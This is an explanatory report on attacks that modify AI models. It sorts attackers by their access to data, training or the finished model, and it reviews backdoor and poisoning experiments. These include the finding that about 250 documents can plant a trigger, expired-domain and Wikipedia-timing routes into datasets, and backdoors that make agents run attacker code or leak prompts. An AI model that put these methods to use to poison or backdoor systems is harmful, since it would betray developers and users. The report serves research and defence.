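# How an attacker's access shapes attacks that modify AI models: data poisoning, training control and direct edits

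## What can be changed in a model, and by whom

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from data, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. An attacker can make such a program misbehave in two broad ways. One is to give a sound model a misleading input, such as an image with carefully chosen noise added. The other is to change the model itself, so that the fault is already there when someone uses it.

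Researchers have studied ways of changing models for about twenty years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case, an attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms, to 2006. Poisoning (the corruption of training data) was the largest concern of companies that deploy machine learning in a survey cited by *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers.

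An attacker's options depend on what they can access. Someone who can only publish web pages can do very different things from an engineer who runs the training or an administrator who can overwrite a file on a server.

### The parts of a deployed model

A chatbot that answers shoppers' questions, for example, is trained on a very large collection of text, called its training data. The training procedure adjusts the model's numbers, called weights or parameters, step by step until its outputs fit that data. People choose the values that steer the procedure, called hyperparameters. One of these is the learning rate, which controls how far each step goes. The architecture is the fixed sequence of operations that the model applies to its input, and designers usually settle it before training starts.

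Run-time settings are separate from the trained model. One is the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Another is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the customer's words. A third is the chat template, which formats the turns of a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model receives as input.

Two lines capture the whole arrangement:

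> weights = Train(data, training settings)
>
> output = f(input; weights, architecture, run-time settings)

The step in the first line happens once or a few times, while the step in the second happens every time someone uses the model. The architecture is part of both steps, since training requires one. In the first line, it is included in the training settings.

For a large language model, Train consists of several runs in a row. Vassilev and colleagues describe the sequence behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model: pretraining on raw internet text, then fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on example answers for an assistant, then reinforcement learning guided by people's comparisons of outputs. Each run uses its own data, and different organisations may carry out different runs. There is also too much training text to read carefully. A model with 520 billion weights may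 need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, according to one estimate cited in the taxonomy.

### When a change reaches the user

A deployed model is one in live use, either inside a company's application or behind an online interface that outsiders can query. Its weights don't change unless somebody trains it again. Bad data published today can therefore affect users only if the developer later does another training or fine-tuning run and the data is included in it.

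The real-world poisonings that Vassilev and colleagues list all avoided this delay by acting after release, on models that their operators kept updating from fresh data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it in 2016, and lasted less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift what Gmail's spam filter had learned. Others submitted near-identical samples of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that pools reports on malicious files, so that it would misclassify that family. If a developer freezes the weights at release, attackers can't poison the model this way until the next training run.

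An edit changes a model file or service that already exists. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the American research organisation, lists several sources of risk: insiders who can reach the development or deployment environment, outsiders with stolen credentials, weakly isolated systems, and tampering while someone builds or packages the model. It also lists the supply chain, meaning the models, datasets and code that a victim takes from someone else. An edit affects only the copy that the attacker changed, so a person who alters a downloaded model at home harms nobody until someone else loads that version.

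### Three levels of access

The two lines above give a simple way to sort attackers, by asking which terms they can replace.

In **black-box poisoning**, the attacker adds to the training data or alters some of it, but has no access to the model or the training run. If D is the clean dataset and P is the attacker's contribution, the developer unknowingly trains on both, D ∪ P.

**White-box training control** means running Train or being able to alter it. An attacker with this access can choose the data, the training settings and the objective, and usually the architecture too.

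In a **white-box edit**, the attacker replaces a finished model's weights, architecture or run-time settings without retraining it.

Some cases are borderline. Someone who downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on malicious examples and republishes it has exercised training control, because the weights changed through a training run, even a short one. A stranger who slips malicious code into a software library that the developer uses for training has also exercised training control, because the code alters the training procedure, Train, even if the stranger never sees the model.

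### One aim, tried three ways

Suppose an attacker wants a shopping chatbot to behave normally until a customer mentions a particular kettle manufacturer, and then recommend that company warmly. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and whatever activates it (here, the company's name) is called the trigger. A trigger can also be a visual pattern or a whole topic.

An attacker who controls only data writes flattering pages about the company and leaves them where a developer's web crawler may collect them. The attacker can't tell whether the crawler collected the pages, whether a filter later removed them, or how much other text about kettles went into the same dataset. To learn the result, the attacker has to wait until the finished model is public and then question it.

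An attacker who controls training is the developer or someone on the developer's team. They can add as many flattering examples as seem useful, test the model, and retrain it if they aren't satisfied.

An attacker who edits a model directly needs write access to the finished file or to the service that runs it. The attacker might change the weights, add a component to the architecture, or alter the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. From then on, customers who mention the company get the altered answer until somebody restores a clean copy.

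Two measures show whether any of these attempts worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, write it as

> attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[M*(x′ᵢ) = yₜ]

where M* is the altered model, x′ᵢ is the i-th of N triggered inputs, yₜ is the output that the attacker wants, and the bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. If testers ask 200 questions that mention the kettle company and the chatbot praises it in 180 answers, the rate is 90%.

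Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. If the chatbot answered 850 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly before the attack and 848 after it, clean accuracy has fallen from 85% to 84.8%, and few operators would notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs the attack to succeed often while clean accuracy stays nearly unchanged. Where accuracy doesn't fit the task, researchers use another measure. For machine translation, Li and colleagues used a standard score of translation quality.

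The formula is hard to apply to the kettle example because a program can't detect praise by checking whether two labels match. A person or another model has to judge each answer. Even a chatbot that hasn't been attacked will sometimes praise a kettle, so a 90% success rate means little without knowing the rate before the attack.

### The poisoner and the insider

The distinction between adding data and altering the model goes back to the first work on backdoors. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) described an insider who can change a learning system's parameters and architecture at will, but set that case aside because it requires a very strong adversary. They studied a weaker adversary, who adds a few samples to the training set and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data.

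The team targeted face recognition systems like those that open doors for employees. The attacker wants the system to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as one chosen person. The team worked with roughly 600,000 images of 1,283 people and, in their main tests, trained a recognition model called DeepID from scratch. With sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. When the attacker only needed slight variations of a single photograph to be identified as the chosen person, 5 poisoned images were enough. The team also tested a "wrong key", a trigger other than the one planted, because they thought a good backdoor should never respond to one. In the kettle example, the equivalent check is whether the chatbot has started to praise rival manufacturers too.

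Fifty-seven images in 600,000 is about one in ten thousand, but that ratio makes the attack look a little easier than it was. The collection held fewer than 500 images per person on average, so the poison was a sizeable addition to the images labelled as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. The attacker also supplied the labels. An outside attacker often can't, because the developer or an automatic process assigns them, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks without control of the labels typically need more poisoned samples. Still, the 2017 experiment showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training process. Researchers have since planted backdoors through poisoned data in audio systems, malware detectors and language models.

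Chen and colleagues also noted that their weak attacker might be an employee, since one compromised member of a data-collection team could insert the samples. "Insider" describes where a person works, so an insider who can only add training images is still carrying out black-box poisoning.

### Knowing a model and being able to change it

An attacker's access includes both what they can see and what they can alter, which the literature often conflates. Cinà and colleagues separate the two as knowledge and capability. Knowledge covers whether the attacker knows the training data, the model (including its weights and training algorithm) and the test inputs. Capability covers how the attacker can influence the learning process and which samples they can modify.

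An attacker who knows everything about a model may still be able to change only its training data, as early attacks on spam filters show. In work from 2008, the attackers composed spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would start to block legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues class the attack as white-box because the attackers were assumed to know the training algorithm, the features it used, the training data and the model, even though all they could do was send email.

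Knowledge helps a poisoner because it allows planning. Cinà and colleagues express the planning problem as one optimisation inside another. Slightly simplified:

> choose P to maximise Error(θ*), where θ* = Train(D ∪ P)

Here θ* stands for the victim's weights after training. The attacker picks the poison P that will do the most damage once the victim has trained on it. To find this P exactly, the attacker needs to know both D and the training procedure. An attacker who lacks this knowledge can gather similar data, train a stand-in model, design the poison against it and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues remark that researchers generally call this approach black-box too, although it assumes some knowledge of the target.

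An attacker can also have more power over a model than knowledge of it. A person who edits a downloaded model can change every weight in it but may not know what data produced those weights. Under the NIST taxonomy's definition for predictive models, a white-box attacker has full knowledge, including of the training data, so a person who can edit every weight but doesn't know the training data is only a grey-box attacker.

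### Why the labels disagree

The meanings of "black-box" and "white-box" differ considerably from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues call the injection of training data black-box poisoning. Li and colleagues use "grey-box" for much the same attacker, who doesn't know the model's architecture or weights and controls less than 3% of the training data. They reserve "white-box" for someone who plants a backdoor in a model and uploads it for others to download.

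Surprisingly, their black-box category includes attacks that need no access to the training process but rely on some other form of access, such as hardware faults that let the attacker modify data in the memory of the victim's machine, or malicious code in the function that training minimises. If attacks are sorted by what the attacker replaces, the memory attack is a direct edit and the code attack is training control.

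*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defences against backdoors, also classes injecting samples as grey-box. Its black-box attacker has only indirect influence, like someone who puts stickers on stop signs in the hope that a camera will record them for a training set. Publishing a poisoned web page seems to fit either category, depending on whether one describes it as injecting samples or as hoping they will be collected.

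| Source | What decides the label | An outsider who adds training data | A builder who releases a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Knowledge of the model | Black-box | Outside the black-box setting |
| Li and colleagues | Knowledge and access together | Grey-box | White-box |
| Abad and colleagues | Knowledge and access together | Grey-box, or black-box if the influence is indirect | White-box |
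| Cinà and colleagues | Knowledge alone | Depends on what the attacker knows | Depends on what the attacker knows |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Knowledge alone | Depends on what the attacker knows | Depends on what the attacker knows |

No usage is consistent with all five, so this report keeps the three levels as defined above. Whether an attack counts as training control or an edit depends on what the attacker can do. "White-box" in those two names means that the attacker can alter the training process or the model, regardless of how well the attacker understands it. "Black-box poisoning" means that the attacker can alter only the data. If a poisoner also knows the model, as in the spam case, the report states that separately.

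### The NIST capability categories

The current NIST taxonomy, of March 2025, goes into finer detail. For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify things or estimate quantities, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- training data control: inserting or modifying training samples;
- model control: taking control of the model's parameters;
- testing data control: altering the inputs that the model receives in use;
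- label limit, which is really a restriction: the attacker can't set the labels of the poisoned samples;
- source code control: modifying the learning algorithm's code, including its random number generator and third-party libraries;
- query access: sending inputs and reading the outputs.

For generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, the list has four entries. Training data control, query access and model control appear again, and resource control is new. Resource control is the power to modify documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.

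Training data control corresponds to black-box poisoning if the attacker has no other access. Source code control is a form of training control. Model control is harder to classify because it covers both people who modify openly available weights and people who use a company's public fine-tuning service. The first group may be making a direct edit, while the second changes the weights through a training run on someone else's machines.

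Vassilev and colleagues also state that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature on predictive AI that require control of both training data and test inputs, since someone has to present the trigger. The intruder in the face-recognition attack does have to put on the glasses, but in the kettle company case the attacker doesn't need to supply the trigger, because ordinary customers type the company's name unprompted.

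Neither list includes changes to the run-time settings of another party's deployed model, such as its template or system prompt. This may be because the taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. RAND does include such changes, since its definition of model manipulation covers configuration and the execution environment as well as weights and architecture.

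## Poisoning pretraining data from outside: the 250-document experiments

An outsider who wants to poison a language model during pretraining has to get text into the training set, and enough of it to change the model. Early researchers mostly assumed the attacker had access to the dataset and measured the effects of the poisoned samples. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker could get the samples into the dataset.

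### How outside text gets into a training set

Many large collections of captioned images are distributed as lists of web addresses, each with a caption. The compilers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Someone who wants to train on the collection downloads each image from its address, sometimes years after the compilers last looked at it. By then some site owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy those names and serve different images from the same addresses. The buyer controls the images but not the captions, which stay in the list.

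Carlini and colleagues found that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. That share is about 40,000 images. To see whether people still downloaded such lists, the team bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none.

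The researchers also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's intended wrong label 60% of the time. The replaced images made up only 0.00025% of the collection, but the researchers allowed a budget of $1,000 for this test because an attacker needs domains whose captions suit the target.

The team's other route targets text through Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of itself that developers train on instead of the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the copying process reaches the article stays in that copy permanently. The process ran on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be captured. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed edits in 6.5% of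 English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

These estimates are now out of date. After the team contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets gained cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from each image's contents. The team also added an option to the most popular download tool that discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This blocks the expired-domain attack for anyone who turns it on, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because site owners resize and re-encode images. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or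 holding back each copy while trusted editors clean it.

More recent work covers the open web as a whole, which supplies most pretraining text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the comment sections under ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment left on a random page ends up in a training set by multiplying three measured shares:

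> 0.034 (pages with a comment system) × 0.719 (test comments that survive text extraction) × 0.055 (pages that then pass the quality filters) ≈ 0.0013

So about one attempt in 750 would succeed, according to this simulation. To avoid harming real sites, the team inserted its test comments into stored copies of pages, then ran them through the filters of one openly documented dataset, Dolma 3. Protections against automated posting would lower the success rate, and a company with different filters might get a very different result.

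### Why researchers counted in percentages

Whether one success in 750 is a threat depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Until 2025, researchers who studied pretraining generally expressed that number as a share of the training data. In an influential 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. Expressing it as a share assumes that the attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows, which seems natural because a larger dataset dilutes the poison more.

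It has a reassuring consequence, though. Larger models train on more text. A common rule is about 20 tokens per weight, which researchers call the Chinchilla-optimal amount after a language model from 2022. If an attack takes a fixed percentage, then

> documents needed = percentage × training tokens ÷ tokens per document

and the attacker's workload grows in step with the model. For a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. At 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 155,000 documents. For the largest commercial models it would be far more, and the sheer size of the training set would be a kind of defence.

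In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that defence exists. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran what were then the largest pretraining poisoning experiments.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each size got its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions, for 24 configurations. They ran each configuration three times with different random seeds, which produced 72 models in all.

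The backdoor was deliberately crude, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, the trigger, and then randomly chosen tokens. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a model useless on some topic, but the team chose it mainly because they could measure its effect during pretraining. Most other backdoors can be measured only after a developer has fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

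To measure gibberish the team used perplexity, a standard score of how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens,

> perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as hard to predict, token by token, as a choice among 50 equally likely options. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary text, let it continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the scores. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that level the damage to the text is plain to see.

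With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded in models of every size tested, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Results were similar with 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The team didn't test any number between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere in that range. Perplexity is an average over many continuations, so the increases aren't attack success rates.

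The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with what the older assumption would have required at each size.

| Model size (weights) | Chinchilla-optimal training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
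| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it was no harder to poison. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. After training on the same number of poisoned documents, the models had learned the backdoor about equally well, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

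Diluting the poison with more clean text seems to matter little for this backdoor. In the runs with half and double the data, the model size stayed the same while the amount of clean text varied fourfold, and the attack still worked about equally well. A plausible reason is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so clean text rarely teaches the model a different response to it, though the experiments don't test this directly. Larger models may also offset dilution by learning more from each example, but the runs at a fixed model size suggest that this isn't the full explanation.

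### What a fixed number means for the attacker

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays the same as models grow, a developer gains no protection by training on more data. A larger crawl may help the attacker, because it includes more sites where an outsider can post. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models scale.

The threat model changes from a well-funded organisation that can publish pages on a massive scale to almost anyone who can write. A kettle company's marketing department could produce 250 pages in a few weeks, but 155,000 would require a large industrial project.

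At the estimated success rate for comment sections, 0.0013, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Their calculation probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because the comments they tested averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 texts as short as a comment would plant the same backdoor. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, it removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the claims written in normal prose kept their meaning.

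That matters for the kettle company, whose poison would be normal prose. Graf and colleagues tested a similar attack. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another, and measured each model's preference between the two. They set the poison as a percentage of the training tokens, but they trained every model on about 40 tokens per weight, so we can convert the percentages into amounts. Two of the models were trained on nearly equal amounts of poison and showed similar effects, although their poisoning rates differed by a factor of ten. The 65-million-weight model, at a rate of 0.01%, was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. The 709-million-weight model, at 0.001%, was trained on about 284,000, and its preference rose by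 11.1 points.

This fits the claim that the amount of poisoned data matters more than its percentage, though other pairs in the same data match less well. For example, with 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, one model shifted by 16 points and a larger one by 11. These results are for models straight after pretraining, and later fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, with no trigger, does have to think in percentages. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text increased. The relative increase roughly followed

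> increase ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. In this formula the damage depends on the share of bad data, and a share of 0.00016% would do next to nothing. The contrast with the backdoor makes sense. General damage has to compete with everything the clean data teaches, while a backdoor only has to establish a response to an input that the clean data hardly covers.

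### A different backdoor, and poison in fine-tuning data

Gibberish is an unusual goal for an attack because the model's output collapses. To check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Full pretraining runs are expensive, so they resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training.

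The researchers varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and how the poison was spread over batches, the groups of examples a model processes between updates to its weights. Again, the attack success rate depended mostly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. It made little difference whether the poisoning began a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway, or near the end.

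When the researchers put many poisoned samples in the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples, to reach a high success rate. The researchers suspect that the model must be adjusted a certain number of separate times to learn the behaviour, so many copies in one batch are partly wasted. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered thinly across batches, so fewer would be needed. Still, the gap between 250 and 4,100 shows that 250 is a result for one backdoor under one set of conditions.

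The team then looked at fine-tuning, where the attacker might be a contractor who writes some of the training examples. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the outcome.

Souly and colleagues also fitted an equation to these runs, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples:

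> attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this equation, an attacker who wants a 50% success rate needs about 17 poisoned samples among 1,000 examples and about 20 among 100,000. The paper's title describes the number of samples as "near-constant" because a hundred times more data requires only about three more. The researchers warn that slightly different data would have produced a different equation, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

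The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The German backdoor passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-request backdoor needed more samples than it had on Llama. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, describes the same pattern in earlier research, where a few tens of poisoned samples were often enough.

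The learning rate, which the poisoner doesn't set, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. When the researchers lowered it on GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. So even in these experiments, the number needed is constant only while the developer's training settings stay the same.

### How further clean training weakens the backdoor

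To see whether the backdoor would last after the poisoning stopped, the team also poisoned Pythia until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but not in any simple way. One model lost its backdoor faster than another at first, and was ahead of it again after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, the researchers drew no conclusion about which mixtures make a backdoor last longest.

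In a separate run, researchers poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's original training, then finished the training on clean data. The backdoor weakened roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. Clean training also made the remaining backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger, but this soon became rare.

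The backdoor decayed further on Llama. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Twenty poisoned examples could plant the backdoor if they came before the clean data, but it took about 100 if they came after it. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

These results affect how the main finding should be interpreted. In the gibberish experiments, the team spread the poisoned documents over the whole of pretraining and measured the backdoor as soon as training ended, so none of the 72 models went through a long stretch of clean training after its last poisoned document. Some developers now finish pretraining on a smaller, carefully selected dataset, which would add such a stretch.

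### Where the evidence stops

None of the 72 models went through the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a pretrained model into a product. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether the backdoors would survive this training, and a small imitation of safety training nearly erased the German backdoor from Pythia. Some later papers still cite their work as evidence that the backdoors survive.

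The models tested were also small by commercial standards. Thirteen billion weights was large for an academic experiment, but the leading commercial models are far larger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which examines how hidden faults could spread through systems built on language models, makes this point and adds that making a model produce gibberish on cue does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

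No exact replication seems to have appeared. In the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder goal. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

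When 0.1% of the data was poisoned and the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest agent's rate was only 13.1%, although it was trained on the same amount of poisoned data. This supports the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. When the trigger was a rare string, even the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

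The team then reduced the poison for the rare-string version. At 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 used in the earlier work, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. This is weaker evidence against the 250-document result than it looks, because the two experiments are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues' documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them add up to 500,000 tokens, only slightly more than the 420,000 in the earlier work. They also measured success after the full course of later training, which the gibberish models never had. And a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so success rates this low are mostly noise. Still, the experiment shows that enough poison to produce gibberish on cue was nowhere near enough for a dependable agent backdoor with that trigger.

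A complicated trigger also raises the number of samples an attack needs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which the backdoor should activate only when every string in a set is present. After 10,000 samples, some runs with sets of nine strings and most runs with sets of ten had not learned this rule to the required accuracy.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning data meant to give a model a particular persona, challenges the idea that only the number of poisoned examples matters. With the number of poisoned examples fixed at 600, adding clean examples of the same kind made the effect stronger. It should have stayed the same if only the count mattered, or weakened if the percentage mattered. When poison made up 60% or more of the data, the persona hardly appeared. Adding general instruction data, which a developer would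 be most likely to mix in, did not strengthen the effect.

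## What the poisoner does not control

In the 250-document experiments, the researchers decided how many poisoned documents went into the training set and knew that all of them stayed in. An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages can't decide how many go in or know whether they all stay in.

### From a planted page to a changed answer

A lot has to happen before a planted page changes what a chatbot tells a customer, and the attacker carries out only the planting.

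An attacker who plants text on a web page needs a crawler to visit while the text is there. Crawlers do collect planted text. SecurityWeek reports that Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for instructions planted for AI systems to read. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks.

The poisoned text then has to pass the developer's filters, which differ between companies and whose details outsiders rarely know. The Chinese company DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it removes web text that looks templated or automatically generated in batches. The filter is meant to protect the model's quality, but it could also remove the pages of an attacker who fills a thousand of them with variations on one text.

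Text that passes the filters may still go unused, because developers often train on only part of the data they have. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues drew 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the total, from a public collection called Dolma. If they drew at random, a document planted in Dolma had about a 5% chance of being included.

The model also has to learn the behaviour from whatever poison is left, under training settings that the attacker doesn't choose. The behaviour then has to survive fine-tuning and safety training, and the developer has to release that model.

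Finally, somebody has to use the model in a way that activates the backdoor. Shoppers will do this for the kettle company, but an attacker whose trigger is a rare string has to get that string into the model's input, for example by putting it on a web page that the model will look up while answering a question.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the kettle company plants 1,000 documents and needs 250 of them in the training set. Crawlers collect half of the documents, and the developer trains on everything that passes its filter. The number that reaches the model depends on the filter's pass rate:

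> 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200
>
> 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 300

The attack fails at a pass rate of 40% and works at 60%. The company doesn't know the pass rate, so it can't tell whether the attack works.

The attacker could plant more documents to be safe. At a pass rate of 40% it would need 250 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 1,250, and at 5% it would need 10,000. But extra documents help only if each one passes or fails the filter independently. Pages written by the same people for the same purpose tend to be similar, so a filter that catches one may catch nearly all of them.

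A small difference in how many poisoned examples survive can determine whether an attack works. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in the fine-tuning data of AI agents. In one set of tests, 80 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate of about 1%, and 100 produced 97%. Not every backdoor will have such a sharp threshold, but an attacker who can't count the surviving examples can't know whether 80 or 100 remain.

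### What survived alignment training

The 250-document experiments stopped before the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had already included that training in their experiments, which used more poison. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, the attacker controlled 100 million of those tokens, or 0.1%.

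The team then turned each model into a chatbot in two stages, often called alignment training. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations, then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The attacker in this threat model knows nothing about either stage. The team wrote the poison as conversations in the formats of five existing chatbots, all different from the format their own models later used.

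They tried four behaviours, each in separate models:

- **Gibberish.** The poisoned chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers were as normal as those of clean models.
- **Leaking the prompt.** The trigger made the chatbot repeat the text it was working from, which in a real product could include the operator's confidential instructions. This also survived. In all but the smallest model, it extracted more text than a handwritten attack did from a clean model.
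- **False or biased beliefs.** This attack had no trigger. The poison favoured one product over another, such as one brand of printer, or stated a falsehood, such as that one river is longer than another when it is shorter. After alignment training, the chatbots still leaned towards the attacker's choice more often than clean ones did.
- **Obeying harmful requests.** This failed. With the trigger present, the poisoned chatbots gave no more harmful answers than clean ones.

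Zhang and colleagues rule out safety training as the cause of the last result. Even before safety training, the models couldn't reliably produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, because it required a coherent answer to a harmful question and they hadn't learned to write one. The trigger often made their text incoherent instead.

The researchers think a more capable model with enough poison might learn the behaviour the attacker intended. The amount needed also seems to depend heavily on the stage of training. A hundred million tokens of pretraining poison failed here, while Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in a finished chat model with a few dozen fine-tuning examples.

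The gibberish backdoor needed far less poison, and still survived alignment training when 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, was poisoned. That is a little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents, so this is probably the best available evidence that a backdoor planted on that scale could last into a finished chatbot. However, commercial developers use much heavier alignment training, and the models tested had seen only a small part of the text used in a full training run.

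The belief experiment is the closest to what the kettle company wants. For each pair of products, the researchers wrote 50 questions and used 40 in the poison. On the other 10, they tested which of two prepared answers the model gave a higher probability. A chatbot can favour a brand in this test without recommending it to a customer who hasn't asked for a comparison. Graf and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning removed most of a similar preference in their larger models, so the kettle company couldn't count on the effect lasting.

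Zhang and colleagues consider 0.1% of the training data a realistic share for an attacker to poison. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which makes up 4.3% of one openly documented training set. Zhang and colleagues multiply these figures to get a little under 0.3% of that training set. This assumes that the attacker makes every possible edit, and Carlini and colleagues expected a real attacker to fall well short of that.

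### Did planted text change DeepSeek R1?

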